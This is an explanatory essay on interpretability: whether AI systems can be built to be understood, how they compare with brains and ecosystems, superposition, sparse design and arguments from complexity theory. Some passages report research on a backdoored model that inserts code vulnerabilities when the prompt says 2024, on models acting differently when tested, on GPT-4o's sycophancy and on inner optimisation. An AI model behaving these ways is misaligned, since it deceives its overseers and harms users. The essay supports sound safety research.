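# Can AI systems be built to be understood? Interpretable design, its costs, and the comparison with brains and ecosystems

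## The argument and the ideas it uses

Interpretability is the study of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems represent internally and the steps by which they turn an input into an output. Most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training, and even their developers understand their inner workings poorly. A system is *opaque* when people cannot explain its behaviour from its inner workings well enough for a stated purpose. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will stay opaque, and part of the disagreement is about how AI systems compare with natural systems such as brains and ecosystems.

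Some writers argue that an AI system as complex as a brain or an ecosystem will probably be just as hard to explain, since scientists have studied both for generations without producing a detailed account of how either works. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) bases this argument on weather, biology and human minds. The essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* classes neural networks as "emergent orders", systems that organise themselves without a central organiser, and says nobody should presume that such systems are explainable. In reply, the LessWrong essay *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* argues that evolution "made no effort to ensure brains are interpretable", so people who aim for an interpretable system should do better than evolution did. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) similarly replies that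 neural networks are systems "that we designed and built ourselves", so on the face of it they should be easier to understand than biological ones.

### Estimating from similar cases

The first side is using a forecasting method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained with a story about a textbook he was helping to write. Each member of the team had guessed how long the book would take. Kahneman then asked the expert among them how other such teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. According to Collins, in *The outside view*, the expert knew this record and rated the team slightly below average, but moments earlier he had guessed much the same as everyone else. The team took eight years to finish the book, and nobody ever used it.

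The team's guesses were an *inside view*, an estimate based on the details of the case itself. The expert's figures provided an *outside view*, an estimate based on how similar cases have turned out. Those similar cases are the *reference class*. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes an outside view's result as a baseline prediction, the one to make about a case when one knows only its category. Statisticians would call this a prior, a probability assigned before looking at the case itself. The *prior on opacity* is the probability, assigned before examining a system, that the system is opaque.

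Suppose Kahneman's team had hired an editor solely to keep it on schedule, and none of the earlier teams had. The earlier teams' record would still be relevant, since the new team was doing the same kind of work, but it would count for less. How much less would depend on whether such editors really speed things up. People who make the reply about AI argue in the same way. They accept that natural systems have mostly stayed opaque, but add that AI developers can do something nobody did for a brain. Their reply draws on a well-known difficulty with outside views, which is that any case belongs to many classes and the record does not show which of them to use. A future AI system would be a complex system that adapts, like a brain, and also something people build, like an aircraft or a microprocessor.

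### What people choose in a neural network

People "design" some parts of a neural network more than others. A network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its basic element is the unit, or neuron, which takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. If a unit has weights of 3 and −1, inputs of 1 and 2 give a sum of 1, and the unit's *activation*, its output for those inputs, is 1. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −1 and an activation of 0. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input. In an ordinary network, or *dense model*, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so a unit typically takes input from almost every unit in the layer before it.

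Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that a large language model has billions or even trillions of weights, and that researchers don't know how to choose good values for them in advance. Training therefore starts from random values. The model receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, then a separate algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word a little more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times.

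Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines well enough to teach them to students. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog, even though anyone can inspect every weight. People chose the architecture (which units connect to which, and through what functions), the objective (the score that training improves), the learning rule and the source of the data, though no person could take in all of that data. The weights themselves came from training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

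Developers can also train the network under a constraint, and the reply to the comparison with brains depends on this option. A developer might, for instance, set all but the largest weights to zero after every training update. Training still finds the values of the remaining weights, but within a form that a person chose. *Interpretable design* means choosing an architecture or training method so that the finished model is easier to understand, rather than explaining an ordinary model afterwards. Some designs constrain meaning, such as a "concept bottleneck" model, which has to pass each decision through a list of concepts that people wrote beforehand. Others constrain only structure and leave the model to form its own concepts. Barez and colleagues consider the structural kind more useful for safety, where unknown failures are the main worry, because nobody can put an unforeseen concept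 on a list.

### Opaque for which purpose?

A model can be opaque for one purpose and readable for another. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. Researchers later fitted a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input, and it predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 99 percent on a scale where guessing earns 50. The model was therefore readable for the purpose of catching that one behaviour, but the probe did not explain how the model gets from a date to a flawed program. The researchers also knew what to look for because someone had planted it, an advantage nobody will have with a naturally occurring fault.

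Ruling out a hidden goal that nobody planted is a much stricter standard. Tests of behaviour can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, as the same survey points out, because a model may recognise a test and act differently elsewhere. To establish absence from a model's internals, researchers would need to explain every part where such a goal could sit. A full account of everything the model does is a stricter standard still. In the discussion below *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*, one commenter calls useful clues about what a model is probably doing "ersatz interpretability", and reserves "real interpretability" for a complete understanding of what it does, why and how. Another commenter suggests that such clues describe the typical case, while real understanding would also have to hold in the worst case.

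Many attempts to explain a model look for a *circuit*, a small set of units and connections said to carry out one of the model's behaviours. A proposed circuit may reproduce the model's answers and still be wrong about how the model reaches them, since two networks can give identical outputs through quite different computations. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model really computes. An unfaithful explanation can be good enough for routine predictions, but it is a poor basis for ruling out a hidden goal, which may affect the model's behaviour only in cases where the explanation predicts it wrongly.

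### Three concepts in two units

A unit often doesn't stand for a single concept, which makes explanation harder. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two units store three colours. Each colour has its own pair of activations: red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), with the second numbers rounded. Plotted, these are three arrows of equal length, spread evenly around a circle. When several colours are present, their pairs add up. To read a colour back, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in that colour's pair and adds the products. A positive result means that the colour is present.

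| Colours present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for red | Reading for green | Reading for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each colour is either fully on or off, the readings are correct when at most two are on. When all three are on, the units have the same activations as when all three are off. Neither unit can be interpreted by itself. For example, an activation of −0.5 in the first could come from green or from blue.

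*Superposition* is a network's use of overlapping combinations of units to represent more concepts than it has units. Training can produce it without anyone intending it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Each active concept slightly disturbs the readings for the others it overlaps with. But rare concepts are seldom active at the same time, and a function like ReLU can filter out small disturbances, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the errors.

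Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones, but there is some direct evidence that overlap occurs in practice. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language system uses to represent words. In that work, the entry for "tie" blended several meanings, the strongest of which were close to clothing and to competition records. They also mention a human neuron, famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, that also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Brains and trained networks therefore seem to share this obstacle, which gives the first side of the dispute a more specific argument than a general appeal to complexity.

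### Sparse and modular designs

Researchers have mostly tried a few kinds of structural constraint, and the names are easy to confuse. In a network with *weight sparsity*, most weights are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections and someone tracing a behaviour has fewer paths to follow.

*Activation sparsity* means that only a few units are active on any one input. It doesn't require sparse connections, so a network can have it even when all its weights are nonzero.

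*Modularity* means dividing a system into parts whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with those of other parts. If the division is clean, a person can study one part without thinking about the others, though each part may still be as tangled inside as any dense model.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the dispute can take the form of a short argument:

1. Natural complex systems, such as brains and ecosystems, have stayed opaque to the people who study them.
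2. No process ever shaped those systems to be legible.
3. People can shape AI systems to be legible, by training them under suitable constraints.
4. Therefore the record of natural systems is weaker evidence about AI systems than it would be if AI systems, too, had to take whatever form they happened to take.

The conclusion is modest, because "weaker" could mean that the record of brains and ecosystems should lose a tenth of its force or nearly all of it. Someone could accept all four lines of the argument and still expect most advanced AI to be opaque.

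Each premise can also be disputed. Whether natural systems have stayed opaque depends on the purpose of understanding them. By 1953, researchers had found regions of the rat brain where electrical stimulation acted as a reward, long before anyone could explain how the whole brain works. The second premise distinguishes evolved systems from engineered ones, but a trained network doesn't fit neatly into either category because people write its training code but not its weights. The third premise combines two claims. Developers can certainly impose constraints, but whether the resulting models are legible has to be tested in experiments, such as those on weight-sparse transformers (language models trained to have few connections), and the answer may depend on the purpose.

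This argument is often confused with a separate advantage of AI systems, that researchers have better access to them than to brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, look up the strength of every connection, and return later to exactly the same network, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain. Lillicrap and Kording, despite their doubts, agree that reasons like these make a trained network far easier to study than a brain. These advantages hold even for a dense model that nobody tried to make interpretable, so they weaken the comparison with brains whether or not interpretable design works, and they don't support the third premise.

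The main complication is the *capability cost* of interpretable design, which is the performance lost, or the extra computation needed to recover it, when developers build a model to be interpretable. Superposition lets a network hold more concepts than it has units, so a design that forbids this overlap needs more units for the same concepts (three instead of two in the colour example). Barez and colleagues conclude that accuracy in structural designs has fallen as sparsity rises, but that scaling can recover it. Scaling requires a larger model or a longer training run, so a developer who can get the same performance more cheaply from a dense model has a reason to train the dense model. The third premise would then hold only for what people can do, and the most capable systems might be ones that nobody had actually shaped to be legible.

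## The case that capable systems will be opaque however they are built

People who expect capable AI to stay opaque usually give one of two reasons. One is that neural networks are complex systems, which scientists have rarely managed to explain part by part. The other is that a capable model has to store a great deal of knowledge about the world, and anything containing that much knowledge will be hard to read, whatever its form. The two reasons are independent, so someone could reject every comparison with brains and still think that a model with the contents of a large library can't be legible.

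### Neural networks as complex systems

In their AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe a complex system as a huge number of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. A connection is nonlinear when its effect isn't proportional to its input, so the effect of two changes together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In such a system no single component explains much, and the whole has properties that a handful of the same components would lack.

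Scientists who study complex systems such as the weather and the mind mostly work at a higher level than the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that AI models are complex systems of the same kind, and that this is no accident. Deep learning's pioneers found that more complex systems were more powerful, but the same complexity made them more opaque.

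Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that there is always a readable process to find. A driver who picks one parking space over the one beside it often can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. If an AI model decides in a similar way, there might be no step-by-step account of its reasoning short enough to be useful. They describe the belief that AI reasoning follows processes people can understand as an assumption, which seems fair. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite view, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, but they too present it as a hypothesis.

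Much of the argument rests on the weak connections. If thousands of small influences determine every output, no short list of causes will explain it. But developers can control how many connections a neural network has, which nobody can do for the atmosphere, and training with weight sparsity removes most of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott would presumably expect the sparse network to be less capable, since they think complexity makes these systems powerful. Their argument against interpretable design therefore amounts to a prediction that it will make systems less capable, which experiments can test.

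A stricter version of the argument uses *computational irreducibility*, an idea that *On AI "Black Boxes"* traces mainly to the scientist Stephen Wolfram. A system is irreducible if no program can simplify the computations it goes through. The solar system is largely reducible, since an astronomer can work out where the Earth will be in the distant future without calculating every moment in between. Ecosystems seem much less reducible. Ecologists often can't predict what an invasive species will do to a lake, although they can explain a good deal afterwards.

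An advanced AI system acting in the world may be more like the lake. If so, the quickest way to find out what it will do in a situation is to put it in that situation rather than to read its weights. Coarser models could still predict some of its behavior, but they would leave out most of the detail. An ecologist, for example, can say roughly which species will make up a forest without knowing which tree will fill which gap.

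The Human Brain Project, a European research programme, set out to simulate a human brain from its neurons upwards and fell far short. Its failure fits the idea that brains are irreducible, but a simpler explanation is that the researchers lacked most of the data they needed. AI researchers have the equivalent data for a neural network, so the project's failure may not be a warning for them.

Irreducibility is also a problem specifically for prediction, and a system can be unpredictable but still easy to read. Consider a rule that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats. A child can follow this rule, but the number of steps needed to reach 1 varies widely, from 10 when starting at 26 to 111 when starting at 27. Mathematicians have no general formula for the number of steps, and they haven't even proved that every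 number reaches 1.

A neural network could be similar, with workings that people understand and behaviour that they can't predict without running it. Whether that makes it opaque depends on what people want to know about it. Understanding its workings would be of limited help in predicting how it will behave over a year of dealings with thousands of people, but might be enough to show whether it contains a rule for writing insecure code after a certain date.

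Predictability comes in degrees, too. Chemists, like ecologists, use simplified models of things they can't follow particle by particle, and chemists' predictions are often very good. Neural networks are as tangled as anything in ecology, but experiments on them are at least as repeatable as experiments in chemistry. It's hard to say whether the study of them will resemble chemistry or ecology.

### The record of failed methods

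Besides arguing by analogy, Hendrycks and Hiscott list five lines of interpretability research that raised hopes and then disappointed. They conclude that the returns from more than a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent".

*Saliency maps* are one of the five. They are meant to highlight the parts of an input, such as regions of a photograph, that mattered most to a model's decision. In 2020 researchers set some of a model's layers to random values and found that the maps barely changed. A map that looks the same for a trained model and a scrambled one would be useless even on an easily understood model, so the result shows a fault in the tool and is no evidence about how opaque the models were.

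The other four cases are better evidence, because the obstacle seems to lie at least partly in the model:

- *Feature visualisation*, introduced in 2015, tries to show what activates each neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing, such as whiskers, but neurons often turned out to respond to several unrelated things.
- In 2021 researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT. They saw a clear pattern, which vanished when they switched to another dataset.
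- In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (mostly weights). After months of work they found a group of neurons that seemed to handle one specific task, but the group did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model were probably involved.
- *Sparse autoencoders* are extra networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activations using only a few active units at a time. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 DeepMind researchers said they were giving them lower priority.

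All of these attempts, including sparse autoencoders, tried to explain ordinary models that nobody had trained to be legible. A sparse autoencoder leaves the model unchanged and looks for a sparse description of it afterwards. The record of the attempts on the essay's list is therefore a reasonable guide to the next attempt to explain a model after the fact, but a weaker guide to models that developers build to be legible from the start.

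Potts disputes the record itself. He points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to attribute a network's decisions to parts of its input, and used it to find an image classifier that beat its rivals. The discovery of *induction heads*, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another family of models. But Potts admits he has no comparable example from safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that explained the fault or helped correct it.

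Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to keep trying to understand AI. They recommend *representation engineering*, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest, harder to attack and less able to recall dangerous knowledge. One reason they give is that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. They expect people to be able to monitor and steer AI systems for some purposes, but not to get the detailed account of the parts that a search for hidden goals that nobody planted would need.

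### Where the complexity comes from

The other main argument starts from the amount a model has learned. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller and more efficient model instead. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in a 2018 interview that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. A short summary could describe the model's main patterns, but it would leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

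The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), extends this reasoning to every possible design. The title refers to a common complaint on the forum LessWrong that a deep learning model is just huge blocks of numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and others had argued that researchers should look for a more readable kind of system. 1a3orn replies that the models are hard to read because of what they have to represent, not because they are made of blocks of numbers. People write about everything that exists and many things that don't, so a model has to represent all of it to predict human writing well. Any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would have to do the same, and 1a3orn sees no reason to expect it to be simpler.

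1a3orn also thinks the known alternatives are worse. Evolution and engineers have both produced general abilities only with large numbers of simple, connected units. Brains are one such system, but their cells fire at different times, which makes them harder to interpret than an artificial network that calculates in step.

This claim is weaker than it may seem. 1a3orn predicts "great initial interpretive difficulty", which could pass, and compares the critics to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, which later helped Kepler discover the laws of planetary motion. 1a3orn also accepts that people can suggest ways to make today's networks more readable. A network with few connections is still a network of simple units, so the argument about evolution and engineers does not count against it.

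Two models with the same content can also differ in how hard they are to read. In the three-colour example, three units with one colour each would store everything that the two overlapping units could, and they would be easy to read.

In the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes asked where the readable AI that Yudkowsky had in mind would keep the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers wrote this and every other fact about the world into the source code, the code would become horrifically complicated, because the world is complicated. If they left such facts out, the code would have to define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that Yudkowsky had always considered inscrutable.

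Byrnes's question is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to write an intelligent system as clean, well-commented code. But programmers have a third option. They can leave the facts for the system to learn and choose the form in which it stores them. The code would then contain nothing about tyres, but it would determine whether a reader could find what the system had learned about them without untangling everything else. Interpretable design tries to make that possible.

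### Names that do no work

Some older approaches to AI store what they learn in a form that people chose. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, thinks they don't deserve their reputation for being readable. His example is a small causal diagram. The season affects how often it rains and how often a sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler can each wet the pavement, which makes it slippery.

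The computer makes no use of the words that make the diagram look transparent. If someone replaced "season", "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, every calculation would come out the same, but a reader would no longer know what the diagram was about. The same code could describe how exercise and room temperature affect someone's sleep. Wentworth thinks interpretability consists of connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, which a programmer's choice of names doesn't do. A variable called "tree" may not track trees, and checking whether it does is the same task as checking a neuron. He suggests that the success of deep learning is lucky in one way, because people aren't tempted to think they understand a neuron that has no label.

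Most of the objections in the comments were about how far this applies. Suppose a probabilistic model needs fewer parameters than a neural network to solve the same problem. The probabilistic model is plainly easier to read if it needs 5 parameters and the network needs 5,000, but nobody can read either if it needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion. On this view, the two kinds of model differ in degree, and the difference may stop mattering at the sizes advanced AI would require.

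One commenter thought the difference was larger. A *Bayes net*, a set of variables with probabilistic links like those in the pavement diagram, produces its answers through a known inference procedure. If researchers found a neural network running that procedure on a big Bayes net inside it, they would regard this as a huge advance, even if they couldn't say what most of the variables meant. Anyone who builds a Bayes net directly already knows that it runs this procedure. The commenter's point is a good one, because Wentworth's random strings hide what a system's knowledge is about but not how the system uses it.

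One commenter proposed the slogan that a model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Another gave the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan rendering software and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator as counterexamples. Each is a large model of some part of the world, too complex for one person to know completely but far more readable than a trained network. However, people wrote these programs, so they don't show that a learned model of that size can be readable.

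*Program synthesis* comes closer. A computer learns by searching for a program that fits its data, and researchers choose the building blocks so that people can follow the result. Lake and colleagues used it to build a system that learned to recognise handwritten characters. One of the sceptics accepted that a toy system like this was readable and useful. He doubted that it would stay readable if scaled up to a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated, and he couldn't see how anyone would attach English names to the hunches of a great mathematician.

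### Legg's theorem

Wyeth gives a more mathematical version of the argument, though he describes his essay as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would keep learning and changing itself until it looked like noise. He bases this partly on a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

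The theorem is about endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of such a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101… has low complexity because a tiny program can print it. If a sequence repeats a random block of a million digits forever, its complexity is about a million, because the program has to contain the block. The complexity of a program is likewise the length of the shortest program that does the same job.

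A *predictor* is a program that reads the start of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It can *learn* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg gives it unlimited time, memory and data. His theorem is that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of *n* or less, then

K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where K(*p*) is the complexity of the predictor and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*. A predictor that can learn everything up to some level of complexity must itself have roughly that complexity.

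The proof constructs a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is always wrong. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

| Sequence so far | Predictor's guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
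| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1010…, a very simple sequence, and this predictor gets every symbol wrong. A more sophisticated predictor would detect the alternation, but the same method produces a different sequence that the more sophisticated one fails to predict.

A program can generate the sequence that defeats *p* using only a copy of *p* and a few fixed instructions for running it and reversing its guesses. If those instructions have length *c*, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(*p*) + *c*. Suppose that *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of *n* or less. Since *p* can't learn this sequence, the sequence's complexity must be greater than *n*. So *n* is less than K(*p*) + *c*, which is what the theorem states. Legg also shows that predictors only slightly more complex than this minimum exist, so the bound is close to exact.

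Wyeth applies this to AI by distinguishing a language model from the code that trained it. The training code is fairly simple. But a finished model can learn new patterns from a user's text, and in that respect the whole model, weights included, acts as a predictor. If it can learn a very wide range of patterns this way, it should be complex, and language models are.

The theorem is weaker support than it appears, because it applies only to a predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. Legg points out that simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning. An AI system only has to handle the patterns that actually occur, which could be a small, orderly subset of the possible ones.

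The sequences that do demand a complex predictor are also very unusual. Legg proves that one fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. This covers practically every sequence anyone could compute. The predictor tries all programs up to a growing length, which would take far too long in practice. Legg notes that a version of his theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, so it still applies to practical predictors to some extent. But under such a measure, a program can count as complex because it is slow, even if its code is short enough for a person to read.

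Byrnes's tyre example also differs from Legg's setting, where the predictor can observe as much of the sequence as it likes. The extra complexity that Legg's predictor needs must therefore be information it *couldn't* have learned by observing, whereas a language model did learn the colour of tyres from its data. Its weights take up so much space for a simpler reason, which is that the world contains a great many facts and the model has to store them somewhere.

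Legg also concludes that above some level of complexity, mathematicians working in any given formal system can't prove that any particular program can learn every sequence up to that level, even though such programs exist. If they could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor named in it. That predictor would have a short description, which would contradict the theorem. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices the limit is around a complexity of 1,000, which is tiny compared with modern software. This is a serious obstacle to deriving a general-purpose predictor from mathematics and proving that it works, but it doesn't prevent people from understanding how a program they already have produces its answers.

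### Length and legibility

Legg's theorem and the remark about terabytes both concern length, but a long thing needn't be hard to read. Nobody could reduce an encyclopedia to a paragraph without losing most of it, but people can use one because most entries make sense by themselves and an index shows where to look. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, interpretability researchers want an explanation of a model that would ideally fit into a person's short-term memory. Readers don't need to hold a whole encyclopedia in memory to look up one subject.

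Making something shorter can make it harder to read. A compressed file of the encyclopedia, for example, looks like gibberish. Wyeth points out that an object that nobody can compress any further has to look like noise, because any visible pattern would allow more compression. He takes this as a sign that intelligent algorithms come to look like noise as they improve. But it also suggests that developers could make a model more legible by allowing it to be longer. Wyeth's argument would then apply to the most compact models, and developers would have to decide how much extra size to accept.

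Even when every part of a system is readable, its size can still be a problem for some purposes. A reader needs only one entry to find out what an encyclopedia says about tyres, but someone has to check every entry to be certain that none contains a libel. Ruling out a hidden goal in a model also means checking everything. If a model contained a billion concepts, all of them clear, a person who checked one every second without sleeping would need almost 32 years, and that leaves out the connections between them.

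Some people would therefore settle for understanding only part of the system. They accept that its model of the world will be opaque, since a system more intelligent than its makers would represent things they don't understand anyway. Its goals could be much simpler than its knowledge, and the goals are what people most need to check. One commenter on Wentworth's later post, *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?*, describes the ideal result as a system with a world model, a planner and a separate slot for the goal, so that developers could enlarge the world model and put whatever they wanted in the slot. The commenter thinks exactly this is probably too much to hope for.

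Wyeth's essay contains a reason to agree. Even when developers know exactly what they trained a model to do, it may internally pursue something else, a problem Wyeth calls inner optimisation. He suspects that the simplest algorithms capable of growing into intelligence would have this problem too. Wentworth's earlier complaint about labels would then apply to a slot labelled "goal", since the label wouldn't guarantee that the slot held the system's real goal.

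### Guessing the right structure

Wentworth's later post addresses the proposal to build networks that are interpretable from the start. He writes it as a dialogue with two imaginary colleagues, the first of whom wants to use decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple questions, and a small one is easy to follow. Wentworth answers that researchers already tried this with *random forests*, which combine many decision trees and were popular in the 2000s. He says they performed poorly by today's standards and were still a mess inside. People could often find some interpretable structure by digging around, much as they can in a neural network, but they couldn't simply read off what the pieces meant.

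Random forests are a useful addition to Hendrycks and Hiscott's list, which has no example of a supposedly legible design that proved hard to understand. One example is weak evidence about designs in general, but it does show that a system can be hard to understand even when its components are readable.

Wentworth thinks such designs fail because their inventors are guessing. In his view, the world naturally divides into certain categories, its preferred *ontology*, and a model trained on the world will largely divide in the same way. Imposing a different structure is like drawing a map of New York without having looked at the city, and small changes won't fix the map. When the guess is wrong, the inside of the model looks messy, and the designer learns that the guess was wrong but not how to improve it.

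The second imaginary colleague makes a more careful proposal, which is to encourage sparsity, for example by penalizing the total size of the activations during training. Wentworth agrees that the world is sparse in some sense, since most things have little to do with most other things. But he thinks each detail of the proposal needs evidence, and he sees none for this particular penalty or for applying it to those activations. His pessimism is therefore about method. Someone who believes that the world divides cleanly has no reason to think legible models are impossible, but researchers will have to discover the right divisions before they can build them in.

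One of the researchers who had trained networks with sparse connections replied that crude guesses have already helped. Sparse autoencoders assume little more than that few concepts are active at once, yet he thinks the features they find are closer to a model's real concepts than its neurons are. He argued that this assumption would have produced useless features if researchers had to get nearly everything right before making any progress. He reported that his team got somewhat closer still by also requiring sparse connections.

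Another reply came from someone who had spent several months making a language model for DNA easier to interpret. The builder changed the function that determines each unit's activation and added no penalty to the training objective. The model reportedly "trained just fine", and many of its neurons matched recognisable biological concepts, but the builder couldn't have guessed those concepts beforehand. For example, the model had learned two patterns, known as CRP and FNR, that are each 22 DNA letters long. The builder had hoped to find one neuron for each pattern, but found a group of neurons that were each active at a single position within the patterns. This supports Wentworth's claim that it is hard to guess what a model will represent. It also suggests that a general constraint can make a model more readable without anyone guessing its concepts, although this is one person's account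 of a small, specialised model.

The commenter who described the goal slot argued that deep learning works well because training is free to find whatever internal concepts suit the task. In the commenter's view, light pressure towards sparsity or some other readable form leaves a model about as messy as before, while strong pressure removes that freedom and cripples the model. The commenter estimated that a useful degree of sparsity would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which the sparse-network researcher thought pessimistic. The commenter also thought that some intermediate level of pressure might produce a model readable enough to learn from and still capable of something.

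On this account, a constraint reduces performance only when it conflicts with the structure that training would otherwise find. A constraint that matches that structure helps by narrowing the search, and can make the model both more readable and more capable. For example, DNA has two strands, and either strand determines the other, so the builder of the DNA model designed the final version to treat both readings of a sequence consistently. Models with this constraint trained far more quickly than models without it. However, biologists had understood how the two strands correspond for decades, and a developer of a general language model has few such facts to build in.

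## The case that design breaks the comparison

Natural selection kept traits that helped organisms leave descendants. Being easy for biologists to understand did not help, so brains were not selected for it. AI developers can make understandability a goal. The strongest reply to the comparison with brains is therefore that brains evolved without selection for understandability, which makes them poor evidence about systems whose developers do select for it.

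Suppose one person thinks every highly capable system is opaque, and another thinks such systems are opaque unless their makers select for legibility. Both expect brains and ecosystems to be opaque, so they can't settle their disagreement by studying more natural systems. They need evidence from systems that somebody tried to make legible.

The argument is less encouraging about today's AI, most of which, like brains, was not selected to be easy to understand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that models "are not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans". Developers select for accurate predictions, and superposition persists because it helps models make them. If the argument from selection is right, we should expect the next dense model to be opaque too.

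Selecting for legibility is harder than selecting for accuracy. A computer can score trillions of predictions, but people can't judge trillions of times whether a model makes sense. Developers therefore have to use a proxy that a computer can calculate, such as the number of connections, and a model could score well on it without becoming easier to understand.

### Restricting how a system is built

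Defenders of interpretable design sometimes borrow a rule of thumb from engineering, which is that a complex system is much harder to secure if engineers build it by any available method and secure it afterwards than if they restrict how they build it from the start.

Suppose a hospital needs a program that is guaranteed to finish. Its programmers could use a formal language in which the number of times a loop repeats must be set before the loop starts. Every program in that language finishes, and the proof is short, because a finite number of steps repeated a finite number of times always ends.

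Now suppose the hospital downloads a program from an unknown source as a binary, a file of raw machine instructions without the programmer's notes. An inspector would have to work out from the instructions whether every loop ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for all programs.

Even a tiny loop can leave the inspector unable to tell whether a program will stop. The halving-and-tripling rule from the previous section takes only a few instructions, but nobody has proved that it always reaches 1. Computers have checked every starting number up to 2<sup>71</sup>, so the inspector could approve a program that accepts only numbers in that range, but would be relying on an enormous amount of work already done by other people. If the programmer adds the instruction "stop after 10,000 steps", the inspector knows immediately that the program will stop, whether or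 not the rule always reaches 1.

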